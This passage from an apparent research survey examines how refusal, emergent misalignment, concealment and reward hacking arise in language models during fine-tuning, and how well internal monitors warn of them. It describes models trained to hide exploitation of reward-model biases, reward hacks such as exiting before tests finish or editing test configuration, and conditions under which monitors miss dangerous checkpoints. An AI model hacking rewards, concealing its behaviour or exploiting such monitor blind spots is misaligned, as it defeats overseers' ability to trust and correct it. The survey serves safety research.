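This redundancy makes the gradual change harder to interpret. Starting from the previous circuit raises the overlap by keeping the search close to that circuit. But the search can also move to another sufficient set of neurons even if the model has not changed, which lowers the overlap. Repeating the search from the same starting circuit on an unchanged checkpoint would show how much the search alone reduces the overlap. Yu and colleagues do not report such a test, so their figures do not measure how quickly the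 model's mechanism changed.

Even if the circuit did change, this would not contradict the stable direction in OLMo. A direction describes the combined output of many components, and different components can produce the same output. Suppose neurons 1, 2 and 3 each add 2 units along the refusal direction at one checkpoint, and neurons 1, 4 and 5 do so at the next. The total is 6 units along the same direction both times, but the two sets share only one of five neurons, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.2.

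The two studies also cover different periods. Yu and colleagues followed the circuit from the base model into supervised fine-tuning. The OLMo comparison includes only the start and end of that period, and OLMo's refusal direction is stable only afterward. The direction in Llama may have been rotating while its circuit changed. To find out, researchers would have to measure both at the same closely spaced checkpoints.

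### When later fine-tuning weakens refusal

Developers often fine-tune a finished assistant for a new task, and this can weaken its refusals even if the new data contain nothing harmful. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens inside the model. One model in the study, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra safety training, gave no harmful answers on a standard test. After brief fine-tuning on harmless instructions, it gave harmful answers to 60% of the test's prompts.

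To see whether the model had lost its refusal signal, the researchers applied its readout to the activation after each layer, as if that layer were the last. They then calculated

refusal margin = highest score of any refusal token − highest score of any compliance token

Before the fine-tuning, the margin of refusal scores over compliance scores became positive in the late layers. Afterwards, the refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and higher, so the margin stayed negative and the refusal signal no longer determined the answer.

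Guo and colleagues locate the cause in the last layers. Copying the final layer's activation from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original margin. This figure is less informative than it seems, because only the readout comes after the final layer, so copying that activation is bound to restore nearly all of the original output unless the readout has changed. Copying activations from earlier layers had a smaller effect, which is better evidence that much of the change happened later in the network.

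They also argue that the refusal answers became more sensitive to small changes in the last layer's weights. By their measure, sensitivity rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. But the loss of refusals could have caused this increase, rather than resulted from it. By the gradient formula above, the gradient is close to zero while the model gives the refusal token a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

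Refusal was also easy to restore. Training on ten safety examples brought the share of harmful answers back to zero, and starting each answer with "I'm sorry" reduced it from 60% to 2%. Guo and colleagues take these results as evidence that the model's knowledge of harmful requests had survived. However, almost any language model is likely to continue "I'm sorry" with a refusal. The quick recovery from ten examples would be stronger evidence if a model without earlier safety training needed many more to learn the same behaviour.

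The surviving refusal scores are therefore the most direct evidence. They suggest that harmful requests still produced the signal, but that its effect on the answer had changed. A developer who monitored only whether the signal was present could have missed that the model had stopped refusing.

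## Do undesired dispositions form anew or reuse what is already there?

Two hypotheses could explain why emergent misalignment is so broad. According to the recruitment hypothesis, the model has already learned to represent reckless or malicious characters from human text. Fine-tuning strengthens such a character because this raises the probability the model assigns to the bad training examples, and the model then behaves badly outside the narrow task as well. The other hypothesis is that fine-tuning forms the disposition anew, through weight changes that serve the narrow task and happen to affect other behaviour.

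If fine-tuning reuses an existing structure, researchers should be able to measure that structure beforehand, produce misalignment by strengthening it in the original model, and prevent misalignment by blocking it during training. If the disposition forms anew, blocking an existing structure should prevent misalignment no better than blocking a random one. Fine-tuning could also do both, reusing an existing structure when possible and forming a new one otherwise.

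### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the structure in GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from pretraining text. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in single domains, such as car maintenance, and compared each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activation rose most and used steering to select the ten with the most control over misalignment.

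The strongest of the ten is a "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm.

The researchers also varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and at 75% for code. The toxic persona feature had already risen at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. Because each share was a separate training run, this shows that the feature responds to a smaller share of bad data than the misalignment score does, but not that it rises earlier within a run.

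The method is biased towards finding that fine-tuning reuses existing features, because a frozen dictionary can only show those features growing stronger. The steering results partly address this objection, since the original model could already respond to the direction, but they don't show that fine-tuning depends on it.

### The same pattern in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers from the same domain, to cancel out changes caused by the topic alone.

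In all four models, bad advice strengthened features for:

- requests to bypass the model's restrictions
- sarcasm
- manipulation
- role-play in which the model steps out of its assistant role

It weakened features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity. But most of the 200 features that changed most in each direction had no evident connection to alignment.

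The researchers chose about 30 candidate features per model by their descriptions and steered the models with them. One in five produced misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning had reached at most 35% in any model. In three models, the researchers also steered with features picked at random from the same lists. These made at most 0.2% of answers misaligned on average, compared with 2% to 5% for those chosen by description.

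How much a feature had changed did not predict how well it steered the model's behaviour. Some features strongly induced misalignment when used to steer an aligned model but did not reduce it when used to steer a misaligned one. A feature that can cause misalignment is therefore not always the one through which fine-tuning produced it.

### A subspace measured before fine-tuning

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested all three predictions on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and fixed the structure before any fine-tuning.

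To find it, Nadaf had the model write an answer under a neutral instruction, then ran that answer through the model twice, once with an instruction describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the writer as carefully cautious. Since the words of the answer were identical, the difference in activations reflects how the instruction described the writer. Nadaf collected these differences for 12 prompts at each of 24 layers and kept the four directions that captured most of their variation. These four directions span the **persona subspace** for one domain.

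Nadaf did this separately for medicine, finance, sport and code. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two such subspaces, their overlap is

overlap = ¼ × (sum of the squared entries of UᵀV)

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average overlap between domains was 0.513, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Random subspaces of this size would have an overlap of 4/5,120, or about 0.0008. Writing style explains only a small part of the overlap between domains. A shared style subspace that Nadaf built in the same way captured 18% of the shared persona subspace.

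For the blocking experiment, Nadaf built a version of the subspace at each of three middle layers. While the model trained on risky financial advice, Nadaf ablated the whole subspace by replacing every activation h at these layers with

h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace. Nadaf switched this blocking off before testing, so the test measured what the weights had learned. The table gives the share of misaligned answers at four checkpoints:

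| | ¼ of the epoch | ½ | ¾ | Full epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.0% | 29.0% | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| Random subspace blocked | 30.1% | 30.1% | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace blocked | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Misalignment was already at its peak at the first checkpoint, so the checkpoints came too late to show how it formed. They do show that blocking prevented misalignment rather than delaying it, since the rate with blocking was still only 0.02% after a second epoch.

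Nadaf also added the leading direction of the subspace to the original model's activations. The share of misaligned answers rose with the length of the added vector, reaching 45.4% when it was 30% as long as a typical activation. A random vector of the same length had no effect. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so once misalignment has formed, it may not depend on this subspace alone.

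### What the blocking experiment leaves open

The main weakness is that blocking also removed the behaviour the training was meant to teach. The model gave bad financial advice in 90% of the narrow tests without blocking and in none with it. A model that had learned nothing from the training data would produce the same result. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment cannot distinguish removing a misalignment structure from removing the ability to represent a bad character at all.

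The random control is also weaker than it looks. It has as many dimensions as the persona subspace, but the model's activations lie much less along them, so blocking them removes less. Nadaf did not run a control that removes an equal share of the activations. Another concern was that the persona subspace overlaps with the direction for the model's assistant character. Nadaf repeated the experiment without that overlap, and the misalignment rate was still zero.

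Nadaf compared the very first training update from insecure code with the first update from the same code presented as teaching material. Betley and colleagues had found that the teaching version causes much less misalignment. In 69% of the question groups, the insecure version's update raised the probability of misaligned answers more than the teaching version's did. But this difference was only about 7% of the effect the two versions shared, and an update from harmless chat had a larger effect than either. After full training, the models trained on the teaching version were, if anything, misaligned more often (4.5% to 8.0%) than those trained on the insecure version (1.8% to 5.2%). The first update therefore only weakly supports recruitment.

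### Blocking that keeps the narrow behaviour

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, avoided most of the loss of the trained behaviour by penalising a few SAE features instead of removing a whole subspace. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a misaligned copy and selected 20 features that could both induce misalignment in the original and reduce it in the copy. They then fine-tuned the original again with a modified loss:

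loss = fine-tuning loss + λ × (sum over the features of max(0, f − f₀)²)

Here f is a feature's current activation, f₀ is its activation in the original model on the same text, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The formula covers features that rise with misalignment, and the sign is reversed for those that fall. The penalty is zero unless training moves a feature in the harmful direction.

Averaged over six domains, this reduced misalignment by 93%, while the models gave the bad advice they were trained to give only about 4% less often. The 20 features were found using financial advice, but they also worked in the other domains. Penalising random features, or those that had changed most, had little or no such effect. Because the models still learned the narrow task, these results are better evidence than Nadaf's blocking experiment that the broad disposition usually depends on a small existing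 structure.

But the misalignment gradually returned with more epochs of training. It also returned when the researchers froze all the layers after the penalised one, so the return did not depend on those layers learning to get around the penalty. Restoring the original model's activations at the penalised layer removed the misalignment, which suggests that the signal passed through that layer along directions the penalty did not cover. A new search of that layer found more features that could control misalignment, and penalising these as well kept the misalignment rate lower.

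The existing structure therefore seems to be the easiest route to misalignment, but not the only one. It is unclear whether the later route also existed beforehand, because the second search used the same frozen dictionary.

### When fine-tuning takes another route

Whether a model reuses the existing structure also depends on how it is fine-tuned. Many of these experiments use **low-rank adaptation** (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank limits how many independent directions the correction can use.

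Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code at several ranks. Misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, and to 0.3% when all the weights were trained. The change in activations had a cosine similarity of +0.17 with the misaligned persona direction at rank 1, and −0.10 with full training. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a model trained at low rank recruits the persona because it has too little capacity to learn insecure code as a separate skill. However, the 7B and 14B models did not show the peak at low rank, and full training moved activations away from the persona even on secure code.

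The type of data matters too. Full training on bad medical advice made about 22% of the 32B model's answers misaligned. In such training, steering the model away from the persona direction raised misalignment from about 24% to about 50%, the opposite of what the simple recruitment hypothesis predicts. Nadaf's explanation, following Drake and Eberstadt, is that subtracting a fixed vector pushes the activations past zero and the weights learn to compensate, whereas removing the component altogether leaves them nothing to compensate for. A failed attempt at prevention is therefore not always evidence against recruitment.

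These experiments show that the structure exists before fine-tuning, but not that it comes from pretraining. Nadaf extracted the subspace from a chat model, so earlier post-training may have shaped it. Drake and Eberstadt found that a misaligned persona direction was already readable in the Qwen base model, with an AUROC of about 0.89. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who found an evil direction early in the pretraining of Olmo 3, also tested its effect after each stage of post-training. The effect weakened only once preference training began, which suggests that post-training reduced a tendency inherited from pretraining. No one has yet shown that Nadaf's subspace and these directions are the same structure.

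### Concealment features by training stage

Concealment may be a different case. *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, a post by Hoffend on the forum LessWrong, examines a version of Llama 3.3 70B that was trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide that it does so. In three successive stages, the model read documents describing the biases, learned to exploit them through preference training, and learned to resist questioning about them.

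Hoffend ran the same 3,573 pairs of concealing and confessing answers through the checkpoint from each stage and followed four SAE features. The table shows how much more active each feature was on the concealing answers:

| Feature | After the documents | After preference training | After training to resist questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33404, absent in the original model | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
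| 53054, deflection with praise | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.040 |
| 6725, deflection with stock self-description | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| 57634 | −0.017 | −0.037 | 0.017 |

The two deflection features distinguished the answers only after the last stage. A detector built on feature 33404 after the first stage would have lost most of its signal in the second stage. Hoffend concludes that learning to exploit the biases had not taught the model to deflect, but training it to withstand questioning may have.

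The study is small, covering one model and four of the 43 features Hoffend had identified earlier. Hoffend had chosen those 43 because they marked concealment in the trained model, so we should partly expect them to stand out at the end of training. All the checkpoints processed the same prewritten answers, so the figures describe how the model represents concealing text, not whether the model was concealing anything itself. Hoffend did not steer the model with the features. The results also don't show whether the features were new, because an old feature that takes on a new function would produce the same table.

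### Which data produced a feature?

If a disposition draws on an older structure, the fine-tuning data explain only part of its origin. To look for the rest, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through their models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated the misalignment features. The top documents were about villains, domination and harmful plans. The models' pretraining data are not public, so the researchers used an open collection instead.

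They then fine-tuned models on these documents, which did not reliably cause misalignment, but questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did, even in other models. The topic alone was evidently not enough, and the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing also mattered. The web documents may still play a role in pretraining, since a short fine-tuning run is a poor substitute for that stage. The ranking also shows only which texts activate a feature, which may not be the texts that created it.

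**Influence functions** address the causal question by estimating how a model's loss on one text would change if a given training example counted slightly more. The classical version calculates this at the final weights and assumes that the order of the training data doesn't matter.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that the second assumption fails for neural networks, which learn in stages. They estimate influence separately at each checkpoint, from weights sampled nearby:

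influence of example i on example j = −Cov(loss on i, loss on j)

A negative value means that more weight on example i would lower the loss on example j. Researchers use the same sampling approach for the local learning coefficient.

The first test of the idea used a small network that learns facts about animals and plants. It learns to separate animals from plants first, and mammals from birds later. Early on, the example "dog" helped the network learn about "sparrow", since both are animals. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, the same example made learning about "sparrow" harder. Retraining without "dog" produced a similar pattern, and leaving out an example only around its peak influence had a larger effect than leaving it out at other times.

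Their theory explains why influence can peak during a transition. Suppose the sampled weights fall into an old solution with probability p and a new one with probability 1 − p. The transition then adds to the covariance

p(1 − p) × (difference in loss on i) × (difference in loss on j)

where each difference is between the old and the new solution. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the two are equally likely and only 0.09 when one has a probability of 90%. In language models, the influence of tokens such as delimiters and parts of repeated sequences also changed abruptly at known stages of training.

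If the same holds for emergent misalignment, a document about a villain could help form a persona feature early in pretraining but have little effect, or even the opposite effect, later. Attribution calculated only at the final checkpoint could miss the document's early role. Lee and colleagues did not study persona features, so their work offers a way to look for the origin of these features but does not identify it.

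### Reinforcement learning

The best evidence for recruitment comes from supervised fine-tuning on narrow, deliberately bad data. For reinforcement learning, most of the evidence is about behaviour.

Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers in a single domain, and it too became broadly misaligned. The researchers suggest that the breadth comes from something already in the model, because a reward is only a number and conveys far less than the written answers used in supervised fine-tuning, which could carry traces of a malicious writer. In its written reasoning, the trained model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

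Under reinforcement learning, a version of o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than the normal one. The supervised experiments with GPT-4o did not show this difference. Wang and colleagues think that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. This explanation fits the mathematics results of Du and colleagues, where reinforcement learning mainly made existing abilities easier to elicit. But their runs were short and rewarded correct answers, so they provide little evidence about how an undesired disposition forms.

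The evidence from reward hacking is less clear. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it scored zero on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature was also more active. This is consistent with recruitment, but the feature may have accompanied the change without causing it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) looked for a similar link. It derived directions for shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated from sentences unrelated to coding, and measured them while models learned to hack rewards. The directions correctly classified all 20 held-out sentence pairs for each concept, so the models represent these concepts outside coding, but this alone does not show that reward hacking depends on them.

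None of these studies blocked a persona feature during reinforcement learning to see whether the disposition still formed. Longer training might change the model too much for an SAE fitted beforehand to capture its features. Wang and colleagues suggest crosscoders for such cases.

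## Do internal signals appear before the bad behaviour?

Wang and colleagues compared separate training runs, so they could not show whether the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o rises before misaligned behaviour within a run. To find out, researchers have to track an internal signal and the behaviour through the same run and compare when each crosses a threshold.

### Lead time

The **lead time** of a signal is

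lead time = step at which the behaviour first crosses its threshold − step at which the signal first crosses its own

A positive value means that the signal came first. The result depends heavily on both thresholds. Suppose that the share of bad answers rises by one percentage point per step from step 100, and that an internal score rises by 0.01 per step from step 80. This one run has four different lead times:

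| | Bad answers reach 6% (step 106) | Bad answers reach 25% (step 125) |
|---|---|---|
| Score reaches 0.1 (step 90) | +16 | +35 |
| Score reaches 0.3 (step 110) | −4 | +15 |

Lowering the signal's threshold lengthens the lead but also causes more alarms in runs where nothing goes wrong. A lead time therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Raising the behaviour's threshold lengthens the lead too, and researchers have not agreed on a value. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) dates the onset of reward hacking to the first step at which half of a model's answers are hacks, while other studies use 25% for hacking or 6% for emergent misalignment. The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the test questions and the judge that scores the answers, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out.

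Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely researchers can measure the lead. If they test a model every 10 steps, they date each crossing to the next tested checkpoint, so a measured lead of zero can correspond to a true lead of almost 10 steps in either direction. A true lead of 4 steps would be measured as 0 in about 60% of runs and as 10 in the rest. The average over many runs would still be about 4, so it is more informative than any single run. With wide spacing, researchers can also miss the whole process, as in Nadaf's experiment on the persona subspace, where misalignment had already peaked at the first checkpoint.

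### Seven directions fixed before fine-tuning

In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced **persona vectors**, directions for character traits such as evil. The method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The vector is a difference of means between a model's answers with and without the trait. Developers can use it to steer the model, or to measure how far fine-tuning moves the model along it.

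Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, use seven directions instead of one, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They fix all seven using the model before fine-tuning. For each trait, they write five system prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite, combine each prompt with 30 questions, and record the activation at the last token of the input. The direction dₜ for trait t is the average of the 150 activations with the trait minus the average of the 150 with its opposite, scaled to length 1.

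At each checkpoint k, they then run 115 neutral questions through the model and calculate the average activation h̄ₖ. The drift along trait t is

driftₜ = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · dₜ / ‖h̄₀‖

where h̄₀ is the average activation before fine-tuning. If h̄₀ has length 100 and fine-tuning moves the average by 3 units against the harmlessness direction, the drift in harmlessness is −0.03. Each checkpoint thus has a profile of seven numbers. A random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, estimates from this profile what share of the checkpoint's answers are misaligned. The monitor raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds 6%.

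Nghiem and colleagues fitted random forests to flag dangerous checkpoints, one for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The calibration runs used LoRA to fine-tune the models on insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture with some harmful requests. They tested the forests on 36 runs with three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. Of the 468 checkpoints in these runs, 217 were dangerous, meaning more than 6% of a checkpoint's answers were misaligned. The forests missed 4 of the 217 (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe checkpoints (2.0%), with an AUROC of 0.989.

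Simpler signals did worse. A monitor based on an evil persona vector missed 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints but flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. One based on the training loss missed 47%. The choice of traits also matters, as a monitor using seven directions for unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9%. The main monitor does not need all of its own seven traits, since it missed only 2.8% with honesty alone.

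The low error rates also depend on calibration data that resemble the test data. Two of the three test datasets consist of bad advice, as do the medical data used for calibration. In a later analysis, Nghiem and colleagues left all the bad advice out of the calibration data but added stories that endorse reckless sports. The monitor then missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints in the bad-advice runs. Without the sports stories, it missed 68%, because the calibration data for three of the four models contained almost no dangerous checkpoints.

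### A median lead of zero

Training on number sequences did not make any of the models misaligned, but the models in the other 24 runs all became dangerous. The monitor's alarm came before the dangerous behaviour in 4 of those runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in 4. With a checkpoint every 10 steps, the alarm's median lead was 0 steps and its average lead was 0.4 steps. The lead was longest for Llama trained on risky financial advice, at 10 steps on average. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the monitor does not give consistent advance warning, but that it takes little compute and is mainly useful for deciding which checkpoints need a behavioural test.

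This design should produce a lead near zero. The researchers fitted the random forest to estimate the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint, so a perfect monitor's estimate would cross 6% exactly when the actual rate does. An early alarm counts as an error, and all five false positives came from runs that later became dangerous. The seven numbers may therefore contain an earlier signal that this monitor was not built to find. To look for one, researchers would have to fit the monitor to the misalignment rate 10 or 20 steps later.

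Chance in the behavioural test also affects the measured lead. The researchers asked each checkpoint 72 questions, once each, so if all the answers can be scored, five misaligned answers are enough to put a checkpoint above the 6% threshold. By the binomial distribution, a checkpoint with a true rate of 4% would cross the threshold about one time in six, and a checkpoint with a true rate of 8% would stay below it about three times in ten. An alarm that comes one checkpoint early or late may therefore be due to chance alone.

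Signals in the weights have not proved more reliable. Earlier work reported that LoRA weights suddenly start moving in a different direction when misalignment sets in. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for this change while training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then prudent advice, then risky advice again. The change appeared near step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases, and they conclude that it does not consistently coincide with misaligned behaviour.

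### Harmful change or any change?

All fine-tuning changes activations, so a monitor could be reacting to the amount of change rather than its content. Nghiem and colleagues tested this with the sports stories. For each reckless story, they had GPT-4o write a cautious one in answer to the same prompt, then trained each model once on the reckless stories and once on the cautious ones. Models trained on the reckless stories gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, compared with at most 0.5% for those trained on the cautious ones.

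In Llama, the cautious stories caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones, but the monitor's estimate of misalignment was only 21% as high. The pattern of the seven numbers evidently carries information beyond the total amount of drift. Across both versions, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. It did worst on Qwen 2.5 7B, where it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints.

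A single trait reading is much less specific. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applied the published monitoring code to a newer Qwen model. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking reading, even though the model's answers became no more self-interested. Making all the advice harmful added a further shift about half as large. Kaplan concludes that such readings can be used to detect harm only by comparison with a matched harmless run.

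Longer training can also cause false alarms. When models were trained on ordinary instructions for up to 626 steps, an alarm based only on the main axis of drift flagged about 69% of checkpoints, although the models' behaviour stayed below the danger threshold. Nghiem and colleagues reduced this share to at most 2.8% in any model by also taking the step number into account and adding a long harmless run to the calibration data.

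After other changes to the set-up, the share of dangerous checkpoints that the monitor missed ranged from none to all:

| Change | Dangerous checkpoints missed | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| All weights trained, instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 8.9%, with a new threshold |
| Phi-4 14B, monitor from the smaller models | 0% | 0%, refitted |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, monitor from the smaller models | 100% | 16.4%, refitted |
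| Start from an already misaligned model | 100% | No reliable setting |

In full fine-tuning, the drift reached its final size within 10 steps, compared with about 60 for LoRA. The AUROC was still 0.93, so ranking degraded less than calibration, as it did for the frozen probes discussed earlier. The researchers chose the new threshold using the test labels, so 8.9% is a best case.

The monitor probably failed on models that were misaligned from the start because the drift formula measures change since the start of the run, which gives such models a drift of zero. After refitting, the monitor flagged every checkpoint at the usual danger threshold. The errors became moderate only when the researchers raised the threshold for both the estimate and the behaviour to about 22%. The monitor then missed 21% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of the others.

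### How small a change can a behavioural test detect?

An internal signal can seem to come before the bad behaviour only because the behavioural test is too coarse to detect the first change in behaviour. Kaplan measured how coarse such tests are. One test has 30 questions, each phrased six ways, about whether a model declines extra resources or influence. Kaplan gave all 180 prompts to every model twice. A model's two results should be the same, and on average they differed by only 0.6 percentage points.

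The smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. For Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, this was about 3 percentage points, because the model nearly always gave the aligned answer and so its results varied little. For the same model with reasoning off, and for Llama 3.1 8B, it was about 6.5 to 11 points. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. Changes in rare behaviour are even harder to detect, and telling a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version of the model.

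Kaplan then fine-tuned copies of the Qwen model on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful. The internal reading in the table is for power-seeking, as a percentage of its shift in the fully harmful run. The other rows give the fall in aligned answers, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice:

| Harmful share of the data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
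|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| Fall in aligned answers, reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Fall in aligned answers, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |

With reasoning on, the internal reading appears to give a long warning of bad behaviour. At a harmful share of 75%, the reading had covered most of its range, but the answers had not measurably changed. With reasoning off, the same model's answers changed along with the reading, so there was no warning. The reading changed before the answers only when the model was tested with reasoning on, and by then the model's disposition had already changed.

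Even at 25%, the lowest share in the table, it is unclear whether the internal reading shifted first. The 4.7-point fall was smaller than the 8 points the test could reliably detect in that comparison. But the shift in the internal reading was hardly clearer, since two runs on the same data with different random seeds differed by 16% of the full shift. Each column is also a separate finished run, so the table shows sensitivity to harmful data, not the order of events within a run.

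### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning leaves more room for an early signal, because a model has to find a loophole before the reward can reinforce it. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for such a signal in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on programming problems. The reward came from a flawed set of tests, which a program could pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, by exiting before the tests finished, or by changing the test configuration. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the flawed tests but less than 10% of a complete set.

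They propose that the model first learns a capability they call PRIME, after the initials of the paper's title. It has three components, which they measured by asking each checkpoint about the same set of programs. The model saw the task and the program but no test results, and two other language models scored its answers from 0 to 5. In the table, a component's onset is the step at which its rescaled score reached 0.25. Sustained hacking means at least 25% of the model's own programs were hacks in two evaluations in a row.

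| | Onset in the direct questions | Onset in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a program solves the task | Step 27 | Step 22 |
| Predicting whether the flawed tests will accept it | Step 47 | Step 43 |
| Explaining how a wrong program can pass | Step 103 | Step 96 |
| Sustained hacking | Step 164 | Step 164 |

The first two components are weak evidence of danger by themselves, because an honest programmer also needs to judge programs and anticipate tests. Beigi and colleagues therefore combined all three into a joint score, the share of known hacks for which the model's answers scored at least 4 on every component. This score crossed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. It also crossed nearby thresholds before sustained hacking, but the researchers call 0.35 descriptive, and a developer using it as a warning would have had to choose it before the run.

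The joint score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate showed. Beigi and colleagues grouped 200 checkpoints from before the onset by joint score and current hack rate. Among those with fewer than 5% hacks, the hack rate 20 steps later was 5% if the score was low and 37% if it was high. This is the best evidence so far that something measurable changes before reward hacking becomes common. But all these checkpoints came from runs that later had an onset, so the comparison does not give a false positive rate for runs without one.

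### Hindsight in the activation results

A developer could not have observed the activation signal at step 22, the earliest in the table, during training. Beigi and colleagues built the three activation directions from the checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had become common, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. The result is good evidence about how the capability formed, but it doesn't show whether a developer could have forecast the hacking from activations. One way to test that would be to apply the directions from one finished run, unchanged, to a new run.

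The directions affect hacking, since ablating all three lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points. Accuracy on ordinary programming barely changed (61% before, 59% after). The model also failed more problems outright, so Beigi and colleagues do not present ablation as a remedy.

A developer could have asked the direct questions during the run, without hindsight. But these questions are another kind of behavioural test, since the model has to write answers. They also require example hacks, and a developer who already has examples of a loophole would normally close it. The 40-step lead therefore applies to known loopholes, but developers most need warning of hacks they have not thought of.

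*Breaking Bad* (2026) avoids this problem by building its signal without any examples of hacking. It uses an internal state that represents a task going badly, by analogy with people who cheat when they are about to miss a goal, and uses steering to test whether this state drives hacking. A developer could define a direction for such a state before a training run and track it across checkpoints. Some work uses "early" to mean before the end of an answer, rather than before a later stage of training. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), for example, detects hacking from activations before the user sees the text.

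### When the hacking stops but the score does not

At step 180, when about 40% of the programs were hacks, Beigi and colleagues also copied the model and continued training the copy with a reward based on the complete tests. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the joint score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps they switched back to the flawed tests, and sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A behavioural test just before that second switch would have suggested that the problem was almost gone.

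The high score is consistent with hacking's quick return but may not explain it. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model tries, and 3% of the programs were still hacks, so training could start reinforcing hacks sooner than it did the first time. In another copy, which received random rewards, the score fell to about 0.15 within 70 steps. Switching that copy back to the flawed tests would have shown whether hacking also returns more slowly when the score is low.

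Behaviour alone can also support a forecast. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-weight model. The simulator tracks only how often each problem leads to a correct program, a hack or something else. Before training a 4-billion-weight model under eight new recipes, they used the simulator to predict the onset of hacking, defined as the point when hacks make up half of the model's programs. The typical error in the predicted median onset was 11.3%. When they used five real runs of a recipe to predict the median onset of five others, the error was 23.5%, because the onset varies so much between runs.

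Beigi and colleagues read the 40-step lead from curves averaged over runs, so given this variation, the lead could be much shorter in a single run. The simulator is also a baseline that internal signals should have to beat, although it works only for hacks that a detector can recognise and needs earlier runs on the same problems.

### Stopping early

A signal that appears only when the bad behaviour does can still be useful, because a developer who saves checkpoints can return to an earlier one. How much of the intended task the model loses by going back depends on whether it learned that task before it became misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) examined this in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* by fine-tuning 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. At every checkpoint, they compared the model's completions of 240 unfinished sentences with those of a copy trained on secure code.

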